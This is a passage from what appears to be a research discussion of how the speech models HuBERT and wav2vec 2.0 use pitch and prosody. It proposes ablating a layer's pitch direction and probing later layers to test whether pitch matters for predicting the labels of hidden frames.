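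This shows that the system as a whole responds to prosody, but not where or how it uses prosody. Flattened speech also sounds unnatural, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input, as it did when Moon and Brenner replaced prosody with zeros.

To test directly whether HuBERT uses pitch, researchers could remove the pitch direction from every frame in one layer, run the remaining layers and measure how well the model still predicts the labels of hidden frames. They would need to compare the loss with the loss after removing random directions. They would also need to train new pitch probes on both the changed layer and the later ones, because later layers might turn leftover nonlinear information back into a form that a linear probe can read. Repeating the test in several layers would show in which layers, if any, pitch matters for the prediction.

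Erasing a speaker's usual pitch and the pitch movements within an utterance separately would be useful, because wav2vec 2.0 may need the movements more. The model has to choose between sound codes from the same recording, so the speaker's usual pitch does not by itself reveal which code is right. Pitch movements might, because they differ from frame to frame.
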